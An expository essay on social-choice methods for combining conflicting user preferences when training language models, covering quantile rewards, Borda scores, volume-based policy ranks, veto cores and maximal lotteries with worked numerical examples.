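Other recent work uses quantiles to put rewards from different tasks or prompts on a common scale. Chen and colleagues apply ranks to the rewards from automatic checkers for tasks such as mathematics and reading charts. Their full method, which also changes how credit is divided within a response, scored highest on most of their benchmarks. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use quantiles to decide when a system should stop generating more answers to a prompt, so that one setting for the trade-off between answer quality and extra generation works for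 every task. None of these experiments, on people or on tasks, measures how well a policy trained on averaged quantiles serves real users with conflicting values.

### Ordinary preference training as a vote

With one reference sample, QRPO estimates a response's quantile as 1 if the response scores at least as high as that sample, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary preference data also consist of binary results like this, recording which of two responses a person preferred.

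The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y over y′),

where P(y over y′) is the share of choices between the two that go to y. It takes its name from an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In the running example, A gets 4 points from Ana and 1 from Ben, B gets 3 from each, and C gets 2 from Ana and 4 from Ben. B and C tie with 6 points, as they did with quantiles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the match is general. If every user always picks the response with the higher reward, the Borda score is the average of the users' quantile rewards, apart from how the two count ties.

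They also prove that a developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry model gets rewards that rank the responses by Borda score. Versions of the result go back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit chooses a number r(y) for each response so as to make the pooled choices as likely as possible. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

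average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z) = Borda(y).

In other words, the fitted model must match each response's overall win rate. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. Since f(r(y)) = Borda(y), one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with both responses in each pair coming from the same distribution. It also assumes that the best fit is finite. This fails in the running example because Ana and Ben always reject the refusal, so lowering its reward always improves the fit. A small penalty on large rewards keeps the best fit finite. The penalty adds λ · r(y) to the left side of the equation, where λ is the size of the penalty, and that side still rises with r(y).

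The least realistic assumption is that each response's reward can be adjusted independently. Real reward models compute all rewards from shared parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that such a model can rank one response below another even when every user prefers the first. Ranking by Borda score can't do this, so real training only approximates a Borda vote.

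*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the theorem to DPO. Under DPO, the responses with the highest Borda scores get the largest proportional increase in probability over the reference policy. Standard preference training therefore already applies something close to a rank-based rule, even if the developer didn't intend it.

When users choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the Borda score averages softened quantiles instead of exact ones, so the ranking of responses can depend on the noise level. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. The first type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. If everyone's choices become noisier, so that each gap in reward counts half as much, the second response overtakes the first in Borda score.

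Shirali and colleagues regard the average reward as the right target and treat any departure from it as a flaw in Borda. In another of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Borda ranks medium first even though it has the lowest average reward, which they call the promotion of mediocrity. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more favourably, as preferring broadly acceptable responses to ones with deep but narrow support. The criticism depends on measuring all users' rewards in the same units. Without common units, we can't tell whether the third type's preference is really slight, so we can't tell whether medium is the worst choice on average.

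### Near-copies

Quantiles and Borda scores depend on which alternatives are included. The table shows the running example with slightly worse copies of some responses added, such as the same answer with a clumsy phrase in it.

| Responses | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5 | 6 | 6 | B and C tie |
| With a slightly worse copy of C | 6 | 7 | 8 | C |
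| With a slightly worse copy of B | 6 | 8 | 7 | B |
| With two slightly worse copies of A | 9 | 8 | 8 | A |

Adding the clumsy copy of C gives C a point from both users, since both prefer the original. B gets a point only from Ana, because Ben prefers even the clumsy copy of C to B. Any of the three serious candidates can win, just as any of them could under the plain sum when the multiplier k changed.

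Language models often produce near-copies because one answer can be worded in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of these wordings in a dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, as well as on what people like. This dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons. In the example from Shirali and colleagues with rewards 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4, suppose that the first two responses come up equally often as alternatives. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% then changes the winner from the second response to the first.

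Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real opinions. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated rewards for the four possible answers in each of three political groups. When all answers were equally common as alternatives, the answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of every group. Shifting a fifth of the probability to other alternatives changed which answer scored highest.

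In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving less weight to responses with close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights, and the fitted rewards rank responses by their weighted win rate.

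For example, three responses at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only a little, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42. Almost all of it belongs to the copy, which is on the side facing the empty part of the square.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy hardly changes the rewards under the weighted fit, and that the standard fit has no such guarantee. They tested both on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted fit's rewards barely changed. They chose the case to show the problem and draw no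 conclusion about how common it is.

The proof requires users' choice probabilities to change gradually as responses become more different, so that users choose almost at random between near-copies. Exact quantiles violate this requirement because even a trivially worse copy loses every time. In the running example, splitting one response's weight equally between C and its copy restores the tie if Ana and Ben pick the original about half the time, but not if they always pick it.

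The weights also require a measure of distance between texts, which the developer must choose. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in one representation and far apart in another. The developer must also decide how large the space of possible responses is (Procaccia and colleagues mainly used a unit cube), since responses near its edge can receive a lot of weight. With per-user reward models, the developer could instead measure distance by how differently users value two responses, but that would require comparing the users' scales again.

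Drawing alternatives from the reference policy makes the choice less arbitrary, because each wording then counts in proportion to how often that policy produces it. But the alternatives may then vary too little. If the reference policy always gives E, then B, C and E itself all have a quantile reward of 1 for both users, so an improvement scores the same as no change. More generally, any response better than everything the reference policy produces gets a quantile reward of 1, however much better it is.

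### Lost intensity

Equal spread means that a user who barely cares counts as much as one with a great deal at stake. Dividing all of Ben's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change the table of quantiles. Errors in the reward model make this worse. If a user's true rewards are almost equal, small errors determine their order, and quantiles give that accidental order as much weight as a strong preference. Softened quantiles reduce this problem, but only by making the result depend on the scale of the rewards again. *Flatter is better* includes a smoothed percentile for a similar reason, since some users give almost everything the same rating.

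Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users badly need that information. The Borda score favours what the majority prefers, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone, so the problem is partly in the data. We know the grant matters more to the poorer students because we know what it is for, but the comparisons don't contain that information.

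Quantiles also distort how strongly one person prefers some responses to others. If a user's rewards for the reference responses follow a bell curve, moving from an average response to one that is one standard deviation better raises the quantile reward by 0.34. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only 0.02. Differences among ordinary responses therefore count much more than differences among extreme ones, such as that between a bad response and a disastrous one. Siththaranjan and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a rule that gives full weight to extreme preferences can serve a small group of extremists.

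Computing quantiles separately for each prompt also removes information about which prompts matter most to a user. In the earlier example with two equally common prompts, Ana's favourite is worth 9 to her on prompt 1 and 1 on prompt 2, and Ben's values are the reverse. Using one product over both prompts gave each user a total of 9. With quantiles computed over the two favourites on each prompt, each user gives 1 to their own favourite and 1/2 to the other's, so every choice ties. Each user may then get a total of 9 or 1, depending on how the rule breaks ties.

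Jacobson and colleagues note the same effect when rewards record whether an answer is correct. Training on quantiles then rewards doing well relative to other answers to the same prompt, while training on raw rewards would maximise the share of correct answers.

A developer can keep some of this information by computing each user's quantiles over all prompts together. Ana's rewards for the two favourites on both prompts are 9, 0, 1 and 0, so her quantile rewards are 1 for the 9, 0.75 for the 1 and 0.5 for each 0. Ben's are the same with the prompts swapped. On prompt 1, Ana's favourite now scores 1.5 in total and Ben's scores 1.25, so the rule correctly picks Ana's favourite there and, by symmetry, Ben's on prompt 2. But this method needs each user's zero point to be the same on every prompt, and comparison data can't guarantee that. Measuring rewards relative to a refusal would fix this,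 but it would bring back the baseline that quantiles were meant to avoid.

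## How can users vote over whole policies?

A user's ranking of whole policies shows which prompts matter more to them and whether they would rather have response B for certain than a coin toss between responses A and C. Rankings of single responses don't contain this information. Each reward model implies a ranking of policies because it gives every policy a value, so a developer could in principle list the policies, rank them for each user and apply any voting rule.

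A list of all policies would be far too long, though. The system in the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues can be in 243 situations, with 6 possible actions in each. Even counting only policies that make no random choices, there are 6²⁴³, or about 10¹⁸⁹. They therefore treat the set of all policies as a geometric shape and measure volumes instead of counting policies.

### From policies to volumes

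The state-action occupancy measure of a policy π, written d(s, a), is the share of time that the system spends in situation s taking action a, in the long run. (Another version gives later steps less weight.) A user's value for the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

Vᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a), added up over all s and a.

A set of numbers d(s, a) describes some policy if it meets three conditions. None of the numbers is negative, they add up to 1, and the system enters each situation as often as it leaves it:

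Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ P(s′, a′, s) · d(s′, a′) for every s,

where the right-hand sum covers all s′ and a′, and P(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in situation s′ leads to s. We can recover the policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total time spent in s. All the conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cube or a pyramid but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are the policies that never randomise, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves for systems whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where they start.

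The running example has one prompt, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each response. The polytope is a four-dimensional simplex (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle) with five corners, one for each response.

A user's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume that the user likes no better:

Fᵢ(v) = volume of {policies worth at most v to user i} / volume of all policies,

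where v is the policy's value to that user. It is also the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for the user. This is a quantile reward with random policies as the reference instead of random responses.

We can work out Ana's rank for B by hand. Ana values A at 10 and B at 7. If we move from corner A towards another corner, her value drops to 7 at B, 3/8 of the way to C, 3/10 of the way to D, or 1/3 of the way to E. The policies she prefers to B fill the smaller simplex formed by A and these four points, which has 1 × 3/8 × 3/10 × 1/3 = 3.75% of the total volume. B is therefore at least as good for Ana as about 96% of all policies.

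| Response | Ana's volume rank | Ben's volume rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (usual answer) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

B and C tied when we ranked single responses, but B is far ahead when we rank whole policies. Ana ranks C third of five responses but values it at only 2, less than almost any mixture with a fair amount of A or B.

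If we multiply a user's rewards by a positive number and add a constant, the value of every policy changes in the same way, because the occupancies add up to 1. The order of the policies and the volumes stay the same, so volume ranks are affine invariant. But volume ranks can change under other transformations that preserve the order of the responses. For example, squaring Ana's rewards, which makes them 100, 49, 4, 0 and 1, changes how she compares mixtures. The small simplex near A then has a volume of 1 × 51/96 × 51/100 × 51/99, or 14%, so B's rank falls from 0.96 to 0.86.

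Volume ranks also solve the two-prompt problem from the previous section, in which Ana's favourite is worth 9 to her on prompt 1 and 1 on prompt 2, and Ben's values are the reverse. Ranking responses separately on each prompt left every choice tied. The policies here form a square whose two axes are the probabilities of giving Ana's favourite on each prompt. Ana and Ben both find the policy that gives her favourite on prompt 1 and his on prompt 2 at least as good as 94% of the square, and every other policy ranks lower for at least one of them. Adding a constant to Ana's rewards on prompt 1 alone doesn't change this, since every policy faces prompt 1 half the time. The constant would matter if the system's actions affected which situations came up, because some policies would then receive it more often than others.

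### A policy that beats 37% of the others for everyone

Alamdari and colleagues call a policy q-quantile fair if Fᵢ(Vᵢ(π)) is at least q for every user. Their description of such a policy as in each user's "top q-fraction" of policies doesn't match this formula. If q = 0.9, the policy is at least as good as 90% of policies for each user, so it is in each user's top 10%.

Their main theorem is that some policy always has q of at least 1/e, about 37%, however many users there are and whatever they want. The policy that proves it is the centroid of the polytope, the average of all its points. For any user, the policies worth exactly as much as the centroid form a flat cut through it. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that if we cut a convex shape with d dimensions through its centroid, each side has at least

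(d/(d + 1))^d

of the volume. This expression is 1/2 for d = 1 and 4/9 for d = 2, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows. So at least 1/e of all policies are no better for that user than the centroid. The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's rewards, so the same policy works for all users at once.

Only cones reach the bound exactly (*An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality*, 2024). A cone's centroid is d/(d + 1) of the way from its tip to its base. A cut through the centroid parallel to the base leaves a smaller copy of the cone at the tip, scaled by d/(d + 1) in each of d dimensions, so its fraction of the volume is the expression above. Any corner of a simplex can be treated as the tip of a cone, so a simplex can produce the worst case for several users at the same time.

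Suppose there are ℓ actions, one situation and ℓ users, each of whom wants to avoid a different action. Under any policy, at least one action has a probability of 1/ℓ or more. For the user who dislikes that action, the policies that are no better than this one are those that take the action at least as often. These form a copy of the simplex scaled by at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ, so their share of the volume is at most

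((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1).

The most any policy can guarantee every user is 0.5 for two users and 0.444 for three. The equal mixture of all actions reaches this level.

Alamdari and colleagues present users who each want a different action as the tight case, but by their own formula this case is easier. Under the equal mixture, each user gets their action 1/ℓ of the time, and the share of policies that are no better for that user is 1 − ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which is 0.5 for two users but 0.556 for three. The theorem is unaffected, because Grünbaum's inequality covers both sides of the cut and reversing the rewards gives the tight case.

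Quantile fairness comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to divide indivisible goods among n people. Each person compares their bundle with a random one that contains each good with probability 1/n. The paper shows that a level of 1/(2e) is always possible if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture in combinatorics is true. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raises the level to 1/e under the conjecture. No higher level is possible for goods, because with n − 1 goods someone gets nothing, and a random bundle is empty with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), the same expression as for the disliked actions. The bound for policies is therefore no longer twice as good as the one for goods, as Alamdari and colleagues described it, but it still has the advantage of not needing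 a conjecture.

The centroid is a poor choice of policy because it ignores what users want. In the running example, it is the equal lottery over the five responses, including refusal, and its ranks are 0.53 for Ana and 0.50 for Ben. The max-quantile rule instead looks for the policy with the highest possible q. For a given q, an algorithm finds the value each user needs, Fᵢ⁻¹(q), and solves a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone at least that much. If one does, the algorithm tries a higher q, and otherwise a lower one. In the example, the rule gives B about 90% of the time and C 10%, and both users rank this policy above 93% of the others. The rule resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it maximizes the lowest rank instead of the lowest fraction any user gets of their largest possible gain.

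### Vetoes, approvals and Borda scores

The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives influence to groups as well as to individuals. Roughly, any x% of the users can veto x% of the policies. A coalition S out of n users blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set whose share of the volume is at least

1 − |S|/n + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The core consists of the policies that no coalition blocks. Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, extended the idea from a finite list of options to a continuous space. They studied parties who train a shared model without pooling their data, and proved that an unblocked model always exists. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same argument to policies.

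With two users, each can block anything below their own median policy, and together they can block anything that is clearly worse for both. Ana's median policy is worth 3.88 to her and Ben's is worth 3 to him, so B is in the core. A and C are not, because A is worth only 2 to Ben and C is worth only 2 to Ana.

To find a policy in the core, the algorithm goes through the users in turn and lets each remove slightly less than 1/n of the total volume, starting with the policies they like least. Any policy left at the end is in the core. The result depends heavily on the order. If Ana goes first, she removes the half she likes less, and Ben then removes nearly everything else except his favourites, which leaves 38% B and 62% C. If Ben goes first, the result is half A and half B. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, point out that voters are also treated unequally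 when they take turns vetoing candidates from a finite list. They show that with random preferences the core contains half the candidates on average, so it usually doesn't identify a single winner.

α-approval counts the users for whom Fᵢ(Vᵢ(π)) is at least α, and picks a policy with the highest count. With α = 0.9, a user approves the best 10% of policies. Several policies often get the same count. In the example, both users approve any mixture of B with between 3% and 16% C. Alamdari and colleagues break such ties by choosing the policy with the highest sum of values, after rescaling each user's values to run from 0 to 1. The result is still affine invariant, but the last step is range normalisation.

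With α = 1, approval voting becomes plurality, in which a user supports a policy only if no other policy is better for them. The Borda rule maximises the sum of the ranks, Σᵢ Fᵢ(Vᵢ(π)).

| Rule | Choice in the running example | Value to Ana (rank) | Value to Ben (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 90% B, 10% C | 6.48 (0.93) | 4.21 (0.93) |
| Borda | 93% B, 7% C | 6.63 (0.94) | 4.15 (0.92) |
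| α-approval, α = 0.9 | 97% B, 3% C | 6.87 (0.96) | 4.05 (0.90) |
| Veto core, Ana vetoes first | 38% B, 62% C | 3.88 (0.50) | 5.25 (1.00) |
| Veto core, Ben vetoes first | 50% A, 50% B | 8.50 (1.00) | 3.00 (0.50) |
| Plurality | A or C (tie) | 10 or 2 | 2 or 6 |

The max-quantile rule also guarantees a minimum Borda score. If a policy is q-quantile fair, every user's rank for it is at least q, so its Borda score is at least qn. No score can be above n, so the policy has at least a fraction q of the best possible Borda score.

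### Which of these rules can a computer handle?

All the rules except plurality require computing volumes, which is hard to do exactly in many dimensions. Randomised methods can approximate the volumes efficiently, and a developer can also estimate a rank by sampling policies. Given the ranks, the max-quantile rule and the veto core can be computed in polynomial time.

Plurality is much harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even about 1/√n of the largest possible number of supporters. They encode the hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Each point becomes a user, and each connection becomes a situation with two actions, one for the user at each end. A user is fully satisfied only if the policy always picks their action, so two connected users can't both support the same policy.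 The largest group of supporters therefore corresponds to the largest set of unconnected points.

Approval voting is easy for α up to 1/e, since everyone approves the centroid, and NP-hard for any α above 7/8. The 7/8 threshold comes from the hardness proof, where each user cares about two situations and wants a particular action in each. A policy's value to that user is the sum of the two actions' probabilities. If we draw both probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum is at most 1.5 in 7/8 of cases. When α is above 7/8, a user therefore approves a policy only if the sum is above 1.5, which requires both probabilities to be above 1/2. We can then round each probability to 0 or 1 and read the policy as true-or-false answers to a hard logic puzzle. These results don't settle how hard the problem is for α between 1/e and 7/8.

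Borda is difficult to optimise because Fᵢ curves upwards at low values and downwards after its steepest point. If the best policy is past that point for every user, maximising the sum is an ordinary concave problem. Without that assumption, the complexity is unknown, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard. They solve both approval and Borda with mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Approval needs one such variable per user.

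Despite the worst-case hardness, the rules could be run on a small problem with 10 users, 243 situations and 6 actions. Each rule took less than ten minutes, but sampling policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. According to the paper, going beyond thousands of users, situations and actions would need better algorithms.

### The warehouse experiment

The test problem has five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or having an incident. At each step, the system can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An uninspected warehouse may deteriorate from normal to risky or from risky to an incident, with probabilities drawn between 0.5 and 0.8. Each user cares about some of the warehouses. An inspection lowers every user's reward by 1. An incident lowers the reward of each user who cares about that warehouse by between 100 and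 250, unless the system is inspecting it at that moment.

Alamdari and colleagues then multiplied each user's incident costs by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of users. With ten users, one person's costs could count up to 40 times as much as another's. They estimated volume ranks from 500,000 random policies and compared six rules on ten random versions of the problem. Two of the rules use the raw rewards. One maximises their sum, and the other makes the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

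The table gives two measures of the results. The Gini index is 0 when all users do equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the users' values, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 users | Nash welfare, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Nash welfare, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
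| α-approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| α-approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Lowest raw value | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Raw sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

In the five-user test, each user cared about a different warehouse. In the ten-user test, users cared about random subsets of the warehouses. With five users, maximizing the raw sum nearly ignored one of them. Maximizing the lowest raw value also did badly, as expected, because all the rewards are penalties and the user with the largest scale therefore looks worst off. The difference between max-quantile and Borda is within the noise for five users. For ten, max-quantile is clearly more equal than Borda, but its lower Nash welfare could be due to chance. Plurality, which isn't in the table, served one user perfectly and ignored almost all the others.

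The experiment confirms that raw rewards with random scales give bad results, but it is weak evidence for choosing volumes over other scale-invariant rules. It did not test a Nash rule with a baseline or a sum of range-normalised values, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each user. Both of the experiment's measures use this same rescaling, so a Nash rule that measures gains from each user's worst policy would have had the highest Nash welfare in every run, by definition. The random scales would not have affected the range-normalised sum, though it might still have served some users badly, since a sum doesn't favour equality.

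### What counting by volume assumes

Treating all policies equally by volume makes the result depend on how the developer lists the options. If A and C are the only responses, the max-quantile rule gives each half the time. If we list C in k different wordings that Ana and Ben regard as equivalent, a random policy puts less weight on A on average, because A is now one of k + 1 responses. A policy that gives A with probability p has a rank of 1 − (1 − p)^k for Ana and (1 − p)^k for Ben. These ranks are equal when (1 − p)^k = 1/2, so A's probability falls from 50% to 29% with two wordings of C and to 7% with ten. Borda scores over responses also depend on how the options are listed.

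Unlike ranks of responses, volume ranks also depend on how bad the worst response is. Adding response F, which reveals something private about Ben, moves the max-quantile choice from 10% C to 4% C, with B making up the rest. If F were worth −600 to Ben instead of −6, the choice would be 33% A and 67% B, and Ben's value would drop from 4.21 to 3.34. Nobody would choose F, but most policies in the simplex include a little of it. At −600, those policies are terrible for Ben, so almost any policy without F ranks near the top for him, and his rank no longer shows that he strongly prefers B to A. Range normalisation has the same flaw, and in both cases it harms the person with the most to fear from the worst response.

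In systems with several situations, "uniform" also has more than one natural meaning. Volume in the polytope weights policies by how often they take each action. The easiest way to sample policies is to draw random action probabilities separately in each situation, but this spreads the policies differently over the polytope and can give different ranks.

### Language models

For a language model, the number of possible responses makes these problems much worse. Suppose that a prompt has N possible responses and that a user's rewards for them have a standard deviation of s. If we draw policies uniformly from the simplex, their values have a standard deviation of only s/√(N + 1), because each policy spreads its probability over so many responses that the good and the bad average out. With 10,000 responses, this is about a hundredth of s. A policy 0.1s better than average is then about ten standard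 deviations above the mean, so its rank is practically 1. An excellent policy's rank is also practically 1, and we could not tell the two apart by sampling half a million policies.

Real language models have far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Every user would rank a model that writes readable sentences above almost all policies, measured by volume, so the ranks would barely reflect the disagreements that matter.

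Treating each token as a separate action doesn't help, because the volume shares stay the same. The occupancies in a tree of tokens are sums of the probabilities of complete texts, so the polytope is still a simplex over those texts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) models text as a sequence of token choices, but it maximises the product of users' values (the Nash product) instead of measuring volumes. Because the Nash product is proportionally fair, the resulting policy is in a different kind of core, in which no coalition could do better for all its members with a share of the probability proportional to its size. A test on a tiny tree with three tokens and four steps agreed with the theory. The policy that maximised the sum of users' values became easy for coalitions to block as preferences grew more polarised.

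A more direct extension replaces volume with a probability distribution that the developer chooses. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for the veto core, where the aim is to find one statement that a divided group can accept. A coalition T blocks a statement if there is a set of alternatives that all its members prefer to that statement, and the distribution produces an alternative from this set with probability above 1 − |T|/n + ε. The distribution could be the output of a language model, which would give gibberish almost no weight.

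Chooi and colleagues' algorithm starts by drawing a number of statements from the distribution. It then picks a random voter, removes the statement that voter likes least, and repeats this step with new random voters until one statement is left. The number of statements needed is proportional to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the number of voters. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With per-user reward models, a developer could use the models' scores to choose which statements to remove instead of asking the voters.

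In their experiment, a language model simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each rule was given only 20 voters and 20 statements. Its score was the smallest ε at which no coalition in the full group would block the statement it chose. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a rule based on vetoes, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0865 for plurality, which did worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609). The measure naturally favours the veto rule. Borda's good result is more informative because Borda isn't designed to satisfy vetoes, but it remains tentative because the voters were simulated.

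This method chooses a single statement and uses only rankings of statements, so it loses the information that ranking mixtures provided. If all five responses in the running example are equally likely, the veto core over responses contains both B and C. The core over policies excludes C because Ana ranks it far below her median policy.

The distribution also replaces volume in determining how much power each group has. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. The minority can block the insult because nearly everything else the model writes is better for them. If the model produced mostly insults, a small minority could no longer block them. Chooi and colleagues therefore argue that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable, and suggest drawing a random voter and generating a statement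 from that person's point of view.

They also suggest weighting statements by the users' average utility, so that a larger coalition is needed to veto a statement people value highly. They first scale each user's utilities to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all statements. This sets a zero and a unit for each user's utilities, and the comparisons used to train a reward model determine neither.

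## What do rules based on majority comparisons do?

A majority comparison uses one fact about each user, namely which of two responses they prefer. Rules built on these comparisons need no unit and no baseline. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the majority margin is

M(y, y′) = P(y over y′) − P(y′ over y),

where P(y over y′) is the share of users who prefer y to y′. If 65% of users prefer y, the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A response that beats every other response in this way is a Condorcet winner.

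### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the three rankings in Condorcet's example have unequal support among 100 people: 40 rank the options x, y, z; 35 rank them y, z, x; and 25 rank them z, x, y.

| Comparison | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 65 | 35 | 0.30 |
| y over z | 75 | 25 | 0.50 |
| z over x | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |

Each option loses to another. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no other choice, random or not, beats on average. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so x gets 50%, y gets 20% and z gets 30%. Against z, the lottery gives x half the time and loses by 0.20, and gives y a fifth of the time and wins by 0.50, so its average margin is 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0. The average margin is also 0 against x and y, so no mixture of the three beats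 the lottery. Option x gets the largest share because z, the only option that beats it, loses heavily to y.

A maximal lottery always exists. Halpern and colleagues explain this with a game in which two players each name a response and one player wins the majority margin from the other. John von Neumann proved that such a game always has a strategy that at least breaks even on average, and that strategy is a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed these lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. Machine learning researchers later arrived at the same idea under the name "von Neumann winner", as *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) notes.

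*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists population consistency as a property of these lotteries, meaning that a lottery that is maximal for each of two groups is also maximal for the two combined. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated responses, which is an advantage over Borda scores. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

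Adding an option can also help an option that was losing. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer a₁ to a₂, so the lottery always picks a₁. Adding a third option creates a cycle, and the lottery then picks each option with probability 1/3, although no voter has changed their mind about a₁ and a₂.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023) applies this idea to training a language model. It compares two policies by drawing a response from each and asking which one a random user prefers. Averaging over prompts gives P(π over π′), the win rate of policy π against policy π′. The training objective is to maximize the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the optimal policy is the maximal lottery.

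Real training does include that penalty, and Halpern and colleagues give the adjusted payoff as

P(π over π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ reference) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ reference).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Training approaches it through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself.

The "Nash" in Nash learning refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Nash learning, the players are two policies, and the users only judge which policy's response is better.

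Nash learning also differs from a vote in which users compare whole policies by value. Ana prefers getting B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, but Nash learning counts this comparison as a tie for her because she prefers A to B and B to C.

### Sixty users like Ana and forty like Ben

With one Ana and one Ben, the margins among A, B and C are zero, so every mixture of the three is a maximal lottery. To get a definite answer, suppose there are 60 users like Ana and 40 like Ben. The last column of the table shows the geometric mean of all 100 users' gains over a refusal. This mean ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product.

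| Response | Majority comparisons won | Borda points | Geometric mean of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 280 | 5.25 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 5.60 |
| C | 2 | 280 | 3.10 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (usual answer) | 1 | 140 | 1.55 |

A beats B, C and E by 60 votes to 40, and everyone prefers it to a refusal, so the majority rule always picks A. It would still pick A if A were worth only 7.01 to the users like Ana, barely more than B, or if A were disastrous for the users like Ben. The Borda score picks B, and so does the Nash product if the policy must always give the same response. If the policy can randomise, the Nash product picks B 73% of the time and A 27%.

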